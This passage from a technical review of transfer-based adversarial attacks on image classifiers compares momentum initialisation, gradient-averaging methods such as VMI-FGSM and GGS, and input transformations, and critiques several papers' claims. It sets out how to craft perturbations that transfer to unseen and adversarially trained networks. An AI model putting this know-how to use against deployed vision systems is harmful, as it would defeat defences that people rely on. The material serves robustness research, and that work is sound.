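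The formula as printed has a problem, because the shift it produces is probably too small to raise success by 8 points. The absolute values of each normalised gradient add up to 1, so with μ = 1 those of $g_t$ add up to at most 9 before the tenth step. Spread over the 268,000 inputs of a 299-by-299 colour image and multiplied by a step of 1.6 levels, this shifts the average pixel by at most 0.00005 levels.

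The code behind these results therefore probably scales the gradient differently. If it divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum, the average shift can reach 14.4 levels by the tenth step. The choice makes no difference in MI-FGSM, because the update uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient. In NI-FGSM it determines the size of the look-ahead step, and different choices could account for some of the spread in the gains.

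### Building up momentum before the attack

When MI-FGSM starts with zero momentum, its first step uses one gradient, its second uses two, and only the last uses all ten. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that the early steps suffer because too little momentum has built up, a problem they call "gradient elimination". They address it with global momentum initialisation, the preliminary attack that GIMI-FGSM runs.

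The preliminary attack starts from the clean image with zero momentum and takes $P$ steps of the usual kind, but each is $S$ times as long:

$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x_t^{adv} + S \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

The attack then returns to the clean image, sets $g_0$ to the accumulated momentum and runs its ten ordinary steps. The chosen values are $P = 5$ and $S = 10$. The published algorithm sets α to ε/T, which is 1.6, although the paper's list of settings gives 1. At 1.6, each preliminary step is 16 levels long, which is the whole budget. The first step produces exactly the FGSM image, and afterwards every pixel is at −16, 0 or +16 relative to its original value, except where it reaches black or white. The preliminary gradients therefore come from the clean image and from points far from it.

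With μ = 1, the starting momentum never decays, so it contributes five of the six gradients summed in the main attack's first step and five of the fifteen in its last. In plain MI-FGSM, the preliminary and main attacks both begin by computing the gradient at the clean image, so an implementation could store that gradient and save one evaluation.

To support their diagnosis, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the direction of the accumulated gradient at different steps. The cosine similarity between steps 1 and 3 was nearly 0.3 lower than between steps 8 and 10. With global initialisation, the gap shrank to less than 0.1. But unrelated gradients would produce almost the same gaps. For such gradients, the similarity between the sums at steps $i$ and $j$ is given by $\sqrt{i/j}$, which is 0.58 for steps 1 and 3 and 0.89 for steps 8 and 10, a gap of 0.32. Adding five earlier gradients to each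 sum changes the two values to 0.87 and 0.93, a gap of 0.06. They also report that gradients have a similarity of nearly zero before accumulation, as the formula assumes. The measurement therefore reflects how many gradients each sum contains and is not evidence that the new starting direction is better.

The success rates are much stronger evidence. The table shows their average percentages without and with global initialisation, for three unseen networks with normal training and three with adversarial training.

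| Surrogate | Normal training: MI-FGSM | With initialisation | Adversarial training: MI-FGSM | With initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 40.2 | 49.9 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| Inception v4 | 48.1 | 58.9 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 51.6 | 65.1 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 53.5 | 66.6 | 19.7 | 19.9 |

Global initialisation adds 10 to 14 points on normally trained networks and less than one point on adversarially trained ones. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows a similar pattern. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, global initialisation raised the average success rate on unseen models from 33.1% to 40.1%. It helped on all twelve victim models, but by only 0.2 points on the adversarially trained one.

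Global initialisation improves attacks on adversarially trained networks more when the attack also transforms its input. Wang, Chen and colleagues added random resizing, gradient smoothing and averaging over scaled copies of the image. With these additions, global initialisation raised the success of examples made on Inception v3 by 7 to 11 points against the three adversarially trained networks. When the attack targeted four surrogates jointly, it raised average success against nine defences from 84.4% to 91.8%.

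### Whether the extra gradients explain the gain

Global initialisation increases the number of gradient evaluations in a ten-step attack from 10 to 15, but it also outperformed a version of MI-FGSM that ran for 15 steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this version with five large steps and ten small ones, keeping the image from the large steps instead of returning to the clean one. With the input transformations, it averaged 68.1% over seven models, including the surrogate, compared with 81.3% for global initialisation.

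This comparison is not entirely fair, because the five extra steps made the attack worse than the ordinary ten-step version, which scored 73.2%. After large steps have moved a pixel to +16, ten small steps can bring it back only to zero, so most later gradients cannot undo an early mistake. The damage was confined to adversarially trained networks, where the control's success rate was 16 to 19 points below that of the ordinary attack. On ResNet-101, the control scored 87.5%, almost the same as the 87.6% with global initialisation.

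Zhang and colleagues' tests on VGG-16 provide a better control. MI-FGSM reached 56.7% at the best setting they found, with up to 20 steps allowed, and 60.7% with global initialisation and the default ten steps. Extra steps alone do not produce this gain, so it matters where the attack computes the additional gradients and that it returns to the clean image afterwards.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also varied the number and length of steps in the preliminary attack. One step improved transfer, and more steps improved it further until the benefit levelled off. Longer steps also helped, with diminishing returns. With α = 1.6, transfer must stop changing once $S$ reaches 20, because every step then sends every pixel to one edge of its range or the other, so longer steps produce identical images.

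Their experiment on video classifiers best isolates the effect of the starting momentum, because the attack took only one step after the preliminary ones. Global initialisation raised average success on five unseen models from 40.8% to 42.0% with one surrogate, from 46.3% to 50.1% with another and from 53.6% to 60.2% with a third. The published averages show larger gains because they include the surrogate itself, which accounts for more than half of each gain. Global initialisation also lowered success on several individual models. With the first surrogate, for example, success fell from 37.6% to 34.6% on one unseen model and from 21.8% to 18.8% on another.

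### Averaging momentum over random starts

A preliminary attack from the clean image follows one path, and the gradients along that path may be unrepresentative of the surrounding region. Zhang and colleagues therefore start several preliminary attacks from different points. Their method, random global momentum initialisation, makes $N$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs MI-FGSM on each copy for $T'$ steps and averages the resulting momentum:

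$$g_0 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} m_{n,T'}$$

Here $m_{n,T'}$ is the accumulated gradient of copy $n$ after its last step. The attack discards all the noisy copies and starts from the clean image with $g_0$ as its momentum. The main experiments use five copies and the ordinary step length.

The table gives average success rates at ten steps, in per cent, for a zero start, global initialisation and the random version, in that order. Zhang and colleagues must have used a version of PI-FGSM with momentum here, since global initialisation sets the starting value of an accumulated gradient.

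| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.6 / 60.7 / 64.4 | 62.1 / 67.6 / 70.5 | 79.7 / 84.9 / 88.8 | 66.2 / 72.2 / 75.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4 / 56.9 / 64.8 | 63.7 / 63.6 / 70.6 | 82.3 / 84.8 / 89.8 | 66.9 / 70.2 / 74.4 |
| PI-FGSM | 60.2 / 60.7 / 69.6 | 65.6 / 66.6 / 72.9 | 82.7 / 85.8 / 90.8 | 65.8 / 68.6 / 75.7 |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0 / 68.2 / 73.3 | 69.2 / 75.1 / 77.6 | 88.2 / 92.6 / 94.3 | 72.4 / 80.5 / 83.4 |
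| VMI-FGSM | 69.5 / 70.6 / 78.1 | 76.5 / 77.5 / 83.4 | 88.5 / 85.5 / 91.7 | 73.1 / 76.0 / 80.4 |

Random initialisation beats both alternatives in all 20 combinations, the zero start by 3 to 11 points and global initialisation by 2 to 9. Global initialisation raises MI-FGSM's success by 5 to 6 points on every surrogate, but its effect on the other attacks is less consistent. It lowers success in three cases: VMI-FGSM on DenseNet-121, by 3 points, and NI-FGSM on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, by half a point or less. The two small losses could be noise, but they still contrast with the gains of 6 to 14 points that Wang, Chen and colleagues report for NI-FGSM on normally trained networks.

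The two groups may not have run the same method. Zhang and colleagues describe global initialisation as running MI-FGSM for a few iterations, and their listed settings include no factor for longer steps. If they used ordinary steps, they left out a component that improved transfer in the original experiments. The models also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

NI-FGSM may have another difficulty, because the size of the momentum sets how far it looks ahead. If the code divides gradients by their mean absolute value, five preliminary gradients could push the first look-ahead point up to 8 levels away on average, and the last up to 22, well outside the budget. This doesn't explain why the combination worked for Wang, Chen and colleagues.

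Random initialisation keeps most of its benefit when the attack with a zero start is also tuned. On VGG-16, with both at their best settings, random initialisation is ahead by 5.5 to 8.6 points. Step-size schedules lost much of their advantage in the same comparison. When Zhang and colleagues removed random initialisation from a combined attack on several surrogates, success fell by 0.4 to 4.8 points on four defences and by 7.2 points on a fifth, randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

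### What random initialisation costs

Zhang and colleagues put the extra computation at around 50%, but they do not state $T'$, the number of steps each copy takes. For a ten-step MI-FGSM attack, the cost in gradient evaluations could be:

| Starting momentum | Extra evaluations | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | – |
| Global, five steps | 5 | 15 | 50% |
| Random, five copies of one step | 5 | 15 | 50% |
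| Random, five copies of five steps | 25 | 35 | 250% |

The stated 50% suggests that each copy takes one step, as does the paper's remark that it uses five copies for a fair comparison with five-step global initialisation. But elsewhere the paper treats random initialisation with a single copy as equivalent to GIMI-FGSM, which makes sense only if the copy takes several steps. The paper also points out that the copies can run in parallel. If five copies took five steps each in parallel, they would add about 50% to the running time on suitable hardware, but 250% to the number of gradients.

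An average of five normalised gradients has an L1 norm of at most 1, so with one step per copy the starting momentum would count for no more than a single ordinary gradient. It would have at most half the weight at the first step and one eleventh at the last. A gain of 8 or 9 points would be large for such a small contribution, which also makes the longer preliminary runs more plausible but doesn't confirm them.

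If the true number is one, random initialisation beats the global version with the same number of gradients. If it is five, the random version uses more than twice as many, and some of its lead may come from the extra gradients. In either case, the method uses few gradients compared with attacks that sample many at every step. MI-FGSM with random initialisation reaches 75.3% from ViT with at most 35 gradient evaluations, while VMI-FGSM with a zero start needs about 210 to reach 73.1%.

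More copies improve transfer further. Going from one copy to ten raised success by an average of 9.8 points across the attacks tested. The nine extra copies require 9 more gradient evaluations if each takes one step, or 45 if each takes five.

### Why the missing normalisation matters

The printed algorithm for random initialisation adds raw gradients to the momentum, both on the noisy copies and in the main attack. This may be shorthand, because the text says that each copy runs MI-FGSM, which normalises gradients. But implementing the algorithm as printed produces a different attack from the one the text describes.

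In the earlier example, the surrogate gives the correct class a probability of 99%, so the gradient carries a factor of 0.01 near the clean image and 0.99 once the attack has succeeded. If each copy takes one step and the random noise does not fool the surrogate, the starting momentum and the first gradient of the main attack both have a size of about 0.01. Once the surrogate misclassifies the image, every new gradient is about 100 times larger, so the starting momentum no longer has any noticeable influence.

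With five steps per copy, by contrast, the preliminary attacks probably fool the surrogate, so their last gradients are large. The main attack then starts from the clean image, where the gradient is about 0.01. The starting momentum is at least 100 times as large as that gradient, so it determines the direction until the surrogate misclassifies the image again. With normalisation, it would be at most five times as large.

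Whether the starting momentum is negligible or dominates therefore depends on the surrogate's confidence, which varies between images. L1 normalisation removes this dependence, and the weights then depend only on μ and the number of preliminary steps.

### Starting momentum and starting perturbation

Starting from a random perturbation is different from random global initialisation, although papers use similar names for them. Lin and colleagues describe PGD, a widely used white-box attack, as adding random noise within the budget to the image and then running I-FGSM from there. PGD has no momentum, and its noise stays in the image, whereas random global initialisation uses noise only to compute $g_0$.

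| Method | Image before the first step | Momentum before the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Default MI-FGSM | clean | zero |
| PGD | clean image plus random noise | none |
| Global initialisation | clean | from one preliminary attack |
| Random global initialisation | clean | average from several noisy copies |

A random starting perturbation affects how far a pixel can end up from its clean value. If the noise starts a pixel at −10 and all ten steps of 1.6 move it up, it ends at +6. From the clean image, the same ten steps take it to +16, whatever the starting momentum. An attacker who adds a random starting perturbation therefore needs longer steps or more of them to reach the edge of the budget. The gains from random global initialisation are not evidence that such a perturbation would help.

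## How many gradients to average per step

Momentum combines gradients from successive steps. An attack can also average several gradients before each step, usually computed at random points near the current image or on transformed copies of it. This often raises the transfer success rate by ten percentage points or more, but it can take many times as much computation.

### Variance tuning

VMI-FGSM, the attack by Wang and He, corrects each gradient using the surroundings of the previous image. At step $t$ it picks $N$ points $x_i = x_t^{adv} + r_i$, where each entry of $r_i$ is uniform between $-\beta\epsilon$ and $\beta\epsilon$, and computes

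$$V(x_t^{adv}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)$$

Wang and He call this the gradient variance, although it is a vector: the average gradient of the neighbourhood minus the gradient at the image itself. The attack adds the previous step's value, $v_t$, to the current gradient $d_t$ before normalising:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{d_t + v_t}{\|d_t + v_t\|_1}, \qquad v_{t+1} = V(x_t^{adv}), \qquad v_0 = 0$$

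The defaults are $N = 20$ and $\beta = 1.5$. With a budget of 16, the neighbours lie up to 24 levels from the current image, which puts many of them outside the ε-ball.

Write $\bar d_t$ for the neighbourhood's average gradient, so that $v_{t+1} = \bar d_t - d_t$. With μ = 1 and normalisation left out, most of the single gradients cancel when the attack adds up its steps:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} (d_k + v_k) = d_t + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \bar d_k$$

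VMI-FGSM is therefore close to MI-FGSM with neighbourhood averages in place of all gradients except the latest. Normalisation prevents the earlier single gradients from cancelling exactly. The first step is the same as in MI-FGSM. At the last step, the printed algorithm computes 20 gradients that it never uses. Skipping them would reduce the total from 210 gradient evaluations to 190 without changing the result.

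Wang and He tested four surrogates. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, on three unseen networks with normal training and three with adversarial training.

| Surrogate | Normal: MI-FGSM | Normal: VMI-FGSM | Adversarial: MI-FGSM | Adversarial: VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 40.6 | 66.7 | 10.7 | 27.2 |
| Inception v4 | 48.0 | 70.4 | 12.9 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 52.9 | 72.6 | 16.4 | 40.5 |
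| ResNet-101 | 53.4 | 71.5 | 19.4 | 38.9 |

Success on the adversarially trained networks at least doubles with every surrogate.

### Enhanced momentum and dual examples

EMI-FGSM places its sample points along a line instead of scattering them. If $u_t$ is the direction of the previous update and the numbers $c_i$ are offsets along it, the attack averages

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t^{adv} + c_i u_t,\, y)$$

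and adds the result to the momentum. With the usual 11 points, ten steps take 110 gradient evaluations.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on VGG-16, EMI-FGSM computed 100 more gradients than MI-FGSM, and its success rate was 9.4 points higher. VMI-FGSM computed another 100 and gained a further 4.5 points. VMI-FGSM needed almost twice as much computation as EMI-FGSM, and its success rate was 7 points higher on ResNet-18 but less than a point higher on DenseNet-121 and ViT.

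Zhang and colleagues matched EMI-FGSM's success rate on VGG-16 with fewer gradients by using "dual examples". Each one starts as the original image plus random noise and is updated with I-FGSM, normally with steps that grow during the run. The attack moves the main image along the average of the dual examples' gradients, without computing a gradient at the main image. With one dual example, the attack therefore computes 10 gradients, as many as MI-FGSM.

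With constant steps, MI-FGSM succeeded 56.1% of the time with one dual example and 65.5% with several. The paper gives the number of dual examples as three in one place and five in another, so the attack took either 30 or 50 gradient evaluations, less than half as many as EMI-FGSM needs to reach 65.0%. Using several dual examples instead of one raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 48.9% to 62.3%. It raised that of VMI-FGSM, which already averages many gradients, only from 75.2% to 77.3%.

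### Copies of the image

Input-transformation attacks change the image before computing the gradient, and many average the gradients from several changed copies. SIM uses copies with every pixel value divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so it needs five gradients per step. Admix mixes in parts of images from other classes, and SSA randomly alters the frequency content of the image, using 20 copies by default. DI, the random resizing and padding used in targeted attacks, normally computes only one gradient, on one random copy.

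TIM approximates the average gradient over slightly shifted copies of an image by smoothing one gradient with a kernel. A 7-by-7 kernel covers 49 shifts with one gradient evaluation instead of 49.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Total for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, alone or with DI or TIM | 1 | 10 |
| MI-FGSM with SIM | 5 | 50 |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 110 |
| MI-FGSM with SSA | 20 | 200 |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 210 |
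| VMI-FGSM with SIM | 105 | 1,050 |

The last row assumes that the attack also makes five copies of every neighbour. Combining methods multiplies their gradient counts, so readers can't tell from an attack's name how many gradients it used.

Using more gradient evaluations does not guarantee better transfer. Wang and He combined MI-FGSM with DI, TIM and SIM, which takes about 50 evaluations. Examples generated on Inception v3 with this attack succeeded 80.7% of the time on the three normally trained networks and 57.1% on the adversarially trained ones. VMI-FGSM without transformations took 210 evaluations and reached 66.7% and 27.2%. Adding variance tuning to the combined attack raised its success rates to 86.1% and 73.2%.

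Zhang and colleagues varied the number of copies from 1 to 20, which had a strong effect on SIM, Admix and SSA but little on DI. They suggest that transformations which change the image more also make the gradient noisier, so the attack needs more copies to average out the noise. In support, they note that DI uses a narrow range, padding the image to only 1.1 times its size. Padding to three times the size improved transfer.

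A simple model shows why the benefit of copies depends on the noise. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared direction and independent noise, and let ρ be the squared length of the shared part divided by that of the noise. The average of $N$ gradients then has a cosine similarity with the shared direction of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{N\rho}{1 + N\rho}}$$

If ρ is 1, the similarity is 0.71 for one gradient, 0.91 for five and 0.98 for 20, so averaging more than 20 adds little. If ρ is 0.1, the similarity is 0.30 for one gradient and only 0.82 for 20.

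For SIM, the number of copies also changes the transformation. If the halving continues, no pixel in the ninth copy exceeds one grey level and the later copies are practically black, so using twenty copies instead of five does not simply make the average more precise.

### Sample number and radius

An attack that samples neighbours has two settings, how many points it samples and how far away they may lie. For VMI-FGSM on Inception v3, Wang and He found that transfer improved greatly up to 20 neighbours and only slowly beyond that. A radius of 0.2ε, about three grey levels, already helped noticeably. Success on normally trained victims peaked at 1.5ε, while success on adversarially trained ones was still rising at that radius.

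*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found the same split with a different attack, GGS, and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Success on normally trained victims peaked at a radius of 2ε, but on adversarially trained victims it continued to rise. Beyond 3.5ε, it declined on all eight unseen models. The paper also varied the number of samples. VMI-FGSM, GRA, GGS and a fourth attack, PGN, all improved substantially up to about 15 samples per step, and GRA, PGN and GGS kept improving after that.

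The best radius therefore depends on a property of the victim that the attacker may not know. The default radii also differ between attacks, as the table shows for a budget of 16. PGN penalises large gradients to find regions where the loss is flat, and needs two gradients per sample point. The success rates are averages over five normally trained and three adversarially trained victims in the experiments by Niu and colleagues.

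| Attack | Radius in levels | Gradient evaluations | Normal training (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | – | 10 | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 24 | 210 | 51.5 | 42.3 |
| GGS | 32 | 200 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| PGN | 48 | 400 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| GRA | 56 | about 210 | 70.8 | 69.9 |

Among the four sampling attacks, the gap between the two groups of victims shrinks as the radius grows, from 9 points for VMI-FGSM to 1 point for GRA. The attacks also differ in other ways, but the radius tests would predict this pattern.

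GGS gets more out of 20 gradients because it chooses the sample points differently. It draws the distance for each pixel at random, as the other attacks do, but takes the direction from the gradient at the previous sample point:

$$\hat x_i = x_t^{adv} + |p_i| \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\tilde g_{i-1})$$

Here $p_i$ is the random noise and $\tilde g_{i-1}$ the previous sample's gradient. In Niu and colleagues' tests, average success on the eight unseen models was 79.9% for GGS, 63.7% for purely random sampling and 58.8% for a version that follows the sum of all earlier sample gradients. Over ten runs with different random seeds, GGS's average from this surrogate varied by about 0.2 points, so random draws cannot explain its 16-point lead over random sampling.

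Even plain random sampling did much better than VMI-FGSM, which averaged 48.1% on the same models with about the same number of gradients. One possible reason is that VMI-FGSM's sum still contains a single unaveraged gradient. This gradient tends to be longer than an average of 20, because averaging cancels much of the noise, so it can outweigh several of the averages. A wider sampling radius may also have contributed.

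RAP, an attack that runs 400 steps and repeatedly searches for nearby points with low loss, averaged only 46.1%. On ResNet-50 it processed 0.25 images per second, compared with 4.7 for VMI-FGSM, although it also ran in smaller batches because of memory limits. VMI-FGSM computes 21 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM, but MI-FGSM was only about nine times as fast, at 43.5 images per second. On ViT, MI-FGSM was 15 times as fast as VMI-FGSM.

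Combining GGS with SIM raised average success on the eight unseen models from 79.9% to 88.9%. With five copies of every sample, SIM increases the number of gradient evaluations from 200 to 1,000. Combining GGS with DI gave 89.1% and needs no extra gradients, because each of the 20 samples can have its own random resizing.

### When random resizing helps and when it hurts

The surrogate in that comparison was trained normally. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, show that DI often reduces transfer when the surrogate is adversarially trained. They ran ten-step MI-FGSM on ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255, with and without DI at every step, and tested the results on four unseen architectures. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI raised average attack success from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. The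 direction was the same on all four architectures.

They also compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. The victim was Swin, and the rates are in per cent:

| Training budget | Without DI | With DI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
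| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Switching to a surrogate with very light adversarial training more than doubled success, a much larger gain than adding DI to the standard surrogate gave. The training budget at which DI becomes harmful is less certain than it looks in the table. With ViT as the victim, DI made almost no difference at budgets of 0.5 and 1 and was clearly harmful only from 2 upward.

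DI changes both the size and the position of the image, and Jiang and Chen tested the two separately. With adversarially trained surrogates, both changes lowered transfer, and resizing did more harm (9.7 points) than shifting (2.3). With standard surrogates, both raised it, and shifting helped more (8.5 points) than resizing (4.4).

Gentler resizing still did harm. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, shrinking by as little as one pixel reduced average success from adversarially trained surrogates by 7.7 points. For standard surrogates, shrinking to 90% of the original width reduced average success by only 0.7 points, while shrinking to 60% reduced it by 6.9. Stronger transformations are evidently not always better, although wider padding had helped in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

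The effect is not universal. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, the default form of DI changed success by less than 1.5 points for every surrogate. In a test of ten attacks on ImageNet, DI made all ten less successful when they used the adversarially trained surrogate, but with Swin as the victim, only four of the decreases were clearly distinguishable from chance. The largest decrease was 15.6 points, for SSA, while the decrease for VMI-FGSM was only 0.6 points.

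Jiang and Chen propose a probe for deciding whether to use DI. It computes the gradient at the clean image and at $K = 5$ nearby points, with noise $\xi_k$ of at most one grey level per pixel, and averages the cosine similarities:

$$\mathrm{LGC}(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\left(\nabla_x J(x, y),\; \nabla_x J(x + \xi_k, y)\right)$$

A value near 1 means the gradient's direction is stable, so DI has little noise to average out. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.64 and the adversarially trained one 0.98. Jiang and Chen propose switching DI off when a surrogate's average exceeds 0.92. They fixed this threshold before testing seven new ImageNet surrogates, and it correctly predicted whether DI would help or hurt transfer for all seven, though one of the effects was too small to distinguish from zero.

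The probe measures how stable the gradient is around the clean image, not how much DI will help or hurt. Adversarially trained surrogates mostly score close to 1, yet the number of points they lose with DI varies severalfold. The surrogate trained with a budget of 8/255 scored only 0.80, so the rule would turn DI on, even though this surrogate loses 6.6 points with DI. On CIFAR-100, the rule was right for three of seven surrogates.

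The probe was right for 21 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and so was the simpler rule of using DI only with standard surrogates. The probe therefore has no measurable benefit for an attacker who knows how the surrogate was trained. The probe could be useful for a downloaded model of unknown origin, but Jiang and Chen did not test that case.

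## Why these settings affect transfer

Researchers explain the effects of these settings in three main ways. An attack may overfit the surrogate, exploiting weaknesses that other models lack. Gradients near the clean image may be more alike across models than gradients further away. Or an adversarial example may transfer because it lies in a flat region of the surrogate's loss, where the loss stays high even if the image or the model changes slightly. Papers seldom work out what these ideas imply for each setting, but the arguments lead to different expectations:

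| Explanation | Iteration count T | Step size α | Decay factor μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | transfer peaks early, then falls | no clear prediction | larger values delay the fall |
| Near-image gradients | few steps, unless early ones count for more | long steps should come first | values above 1 should help |
| Flat regions | extra steps help if they lead somewhere flatter | long steps help by skipping narrow peaks | enough momentum to pass narrow peaks |

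The values of μ that transferred best in experiments, 1.0 and 1.2, are compatible with all three explanations. Most of the evidence that distinguishes the explanations comes from T, α and the points where an attack computes its gradients.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

The overfitting account is based on an analogy with training neural networks. In Niu and colleagues' version, the adversarial example corresponds to the parameters, the surrogate to the training data and the victims to the test data. Attacking a single surrogate is then like fitting about 268,000 adjustable pixel values to a single training example.

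Plain I-FGSM fits the overfitting analogy, since its success on victims falls as T grows while its success on the surrogate stays near 100%. Common remedies for overfitting also improve transfer. Attacking three surrogates at once, which corresponds to using more training data, makes ten-step I-FGSM transfer better than FGSM. Random resizing, which corresponds to data augmentation, usually helps when the surrogate has had standard training.

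VMI-FGSM is harder to explain, because its transfer was still improving at 20 steps. One possible reason is that it climbs a different function. Averaging gradients over random offsets $r$ gives, in expectation, the gradient of a smoothed loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla J(x' + r, y)\right] = \nabla \bar J(x', y), \qquad \bar J(x', y) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[J(x' + r, y)\right]$$

VMI-FGSM averages gradients over copies of the image with each pixel randomly shifted by up to 24 grey levels, so fine irregularities in the surrogate's loss largely cancel. If those irregularities are specific to the surrogate, the attack should overfit less and extra steps should reduce transfer less.

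Niu and colleagues argue that random samples give an unsteady direction, which makes each step less efficient. This suggests another explanation, that the attack increases the loss slowly and so is still improving at 20 steps, even if it would overfit later. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could run VMI-FGSM for much longer and record the smoothed loss on the surrogate alongside success on the victims. If success fell while the smoothed loss kept rising, that would point to delayed overfitting.

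The overfitting analogy also doesn't predict when transfer should peak. Transfer declines within ten steps for I-FGSM, but was still improving between 100 and 300 steps for targeted attacks with the logit loss. Unless researchers measure overfitting separately from transfer, calling an attack overfitted means little more than that it works better on the surrogate than on the victim.

### Gradients near the clean image

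In *Bag of Tricks*, Zhang and colleagues take I-FGSM's decline as a sign that gradients near the clean image matter most for transfer. Decreasing step schedules give these gradients more weight but leave the last steps too short to be useful. The dual-example method is designed to compute more of its gradients near the clean image without wasting the later steps.

The main image moves along the average gradient of one or more noisy copies, while each copy moves along the sign of its own gradient. The copies are meant to take short steps early and longer ones later, so they stay near their starting points for most of the run.

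Zhang and colleagues tested a constant step size and the reverse of each of their four decreasing schedules. The table gives I-FGSM's average success rates in per cent, first with one copy and then with several. The second column shows the share of a copy's total movement that occurs in the first five of ten steps.

| Steps | Movement in first five steps | VGG-16 surrogate | ResNet-18 surrogate |
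|---|---|---|---|
| Plain I-FGSM, no copies | 50% | 36.1 | 41.4 |
| Constant | 50% | 48.9 / 62.3 | 52.8 / 67.3 |
| Power, reversed | 33% | 48.9 / 62.1 | 54.1 / 66.7 |
| Logarithmic, reversed | 32% | 50.6 / 62.9 | 54.0 / 66.5 |
| Linear, reversed | 22% | 40.9 / 62.0 | 53.7 / 66.7 |
| Exponential, reversed | 1% | 39.3 / 61.9 | 53.1 / 65.9 |

If closeness to the clean image caused the gain, the copies that start most slowly should help most. But with one copy on VGG-16, the two slowest schedules help least, and on ResNet-18, all five versions are within 1.3 points of each other.

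The constant-step result raises a more basic problem. With a single copy and no momentum, the copy and the main image follow the same gradient and so make identical moves. If $n$ is the copy's noise and $\delta_t$ is the change to the main image after $t$ steps, and clipping does not interfere, the next gradient comes from these points:

$$\text{plain I-FGSM: } x + \delta_t \qquad\qquad \text{one dual example: } x + n + \delta_t$$

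The noisy copy has moved as far as the image in plain I-FGSM and also carries the noise, so it is usually further from the clean image. Closeness to the clean image therefore cannot explain the rise from 36.1% to 48.9%. The attack also uses no extra gradients, so the noise is the likely cause. The attack develops its perturbation on a noisy image and applies it to the clean one, so the perturbation cannot rely on details of the surrogate's loss at one exact point. This fits the overfitting explanation better than the one the experiment was meant to support.

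The further rise to 62.3% may come from the extra gradients that several copies require. With several copies, the schedule changes success by only one point on VGG-16, which suggests that averaging matters more than how slowly the copies move. The experiments do not include a control that uses the same number of noisy copies but keeps them centred on the current main image.

The MI-FGSM results are somewhat better evidence that gradients taken near the image help transfer. With one copy on VGG-16, switching from constant steps to the reversed exponential schedule raises success from 56.1% to 61.5%. Under that schedule, six of the ten gradients are taken within 0.11 levels of the copy's starting point. In the algorithm as printed, the main image moves by the same growing steps, and the last step covers about 10 of the 16 levels. Momentum keeps the early gradients, so this long step follows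 the sum of all ten, whereas in I-FGSM it follows only the last gradient. On ResNet-18, however, the same change raises success by only 1.6 points.

Other attacks, including global momentum initialisation and GRA, transfer better by using gradients computed far from the clean image. Staying close to the clean image may therefore help transfer, but it isn't necessary.

### Flat regions of the loss

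The flatness account comes from research on training, where parameters in a broad, flat minimum of the loss often perform better on new data than parameters in a narrow one. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to images. They argue that if an adversarial example sits on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss, a slight change in the model can shift the peak and leave the example with a low loss, whereas on a broad plateau the loss would stay high.

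Their attack, RAP, looks for the point near the current image where the loss is lowest, and then raises the loss there:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x' + n, y)$$

The search radius $\epsilon_n$ is usually 16 levels, the same as the perturbation budget. Each search takes ten gradient evaluations, and updating the image takes one more. Qin and colleagues run 400 steps and start the searches at step 100, because RAP does slightly worse than ordinary attacks early on and overtakes them later. They suggest that seeking a flat region doesn't help while the attack is still weak on the surrogate. The full run takes about 3,400 gradient evaluations, compared with 210 for ten-step VMI-FGSM. In Niu and colleagues' tests, RAP still transferred slightly less well than VMI-FGSM, so seeking flatness does not guarantee better transfer.

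The PGN attack measures flatness by the size of the gradient. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, subtract a penalty from the loss, proportional to the largest gradient within a radius ζ:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left[ J(x', y) - \lambda \max_{x'' \in \mathcal{B}_\zeta(x')} \|\nabla J(x'', y)\|_2 \right]$$

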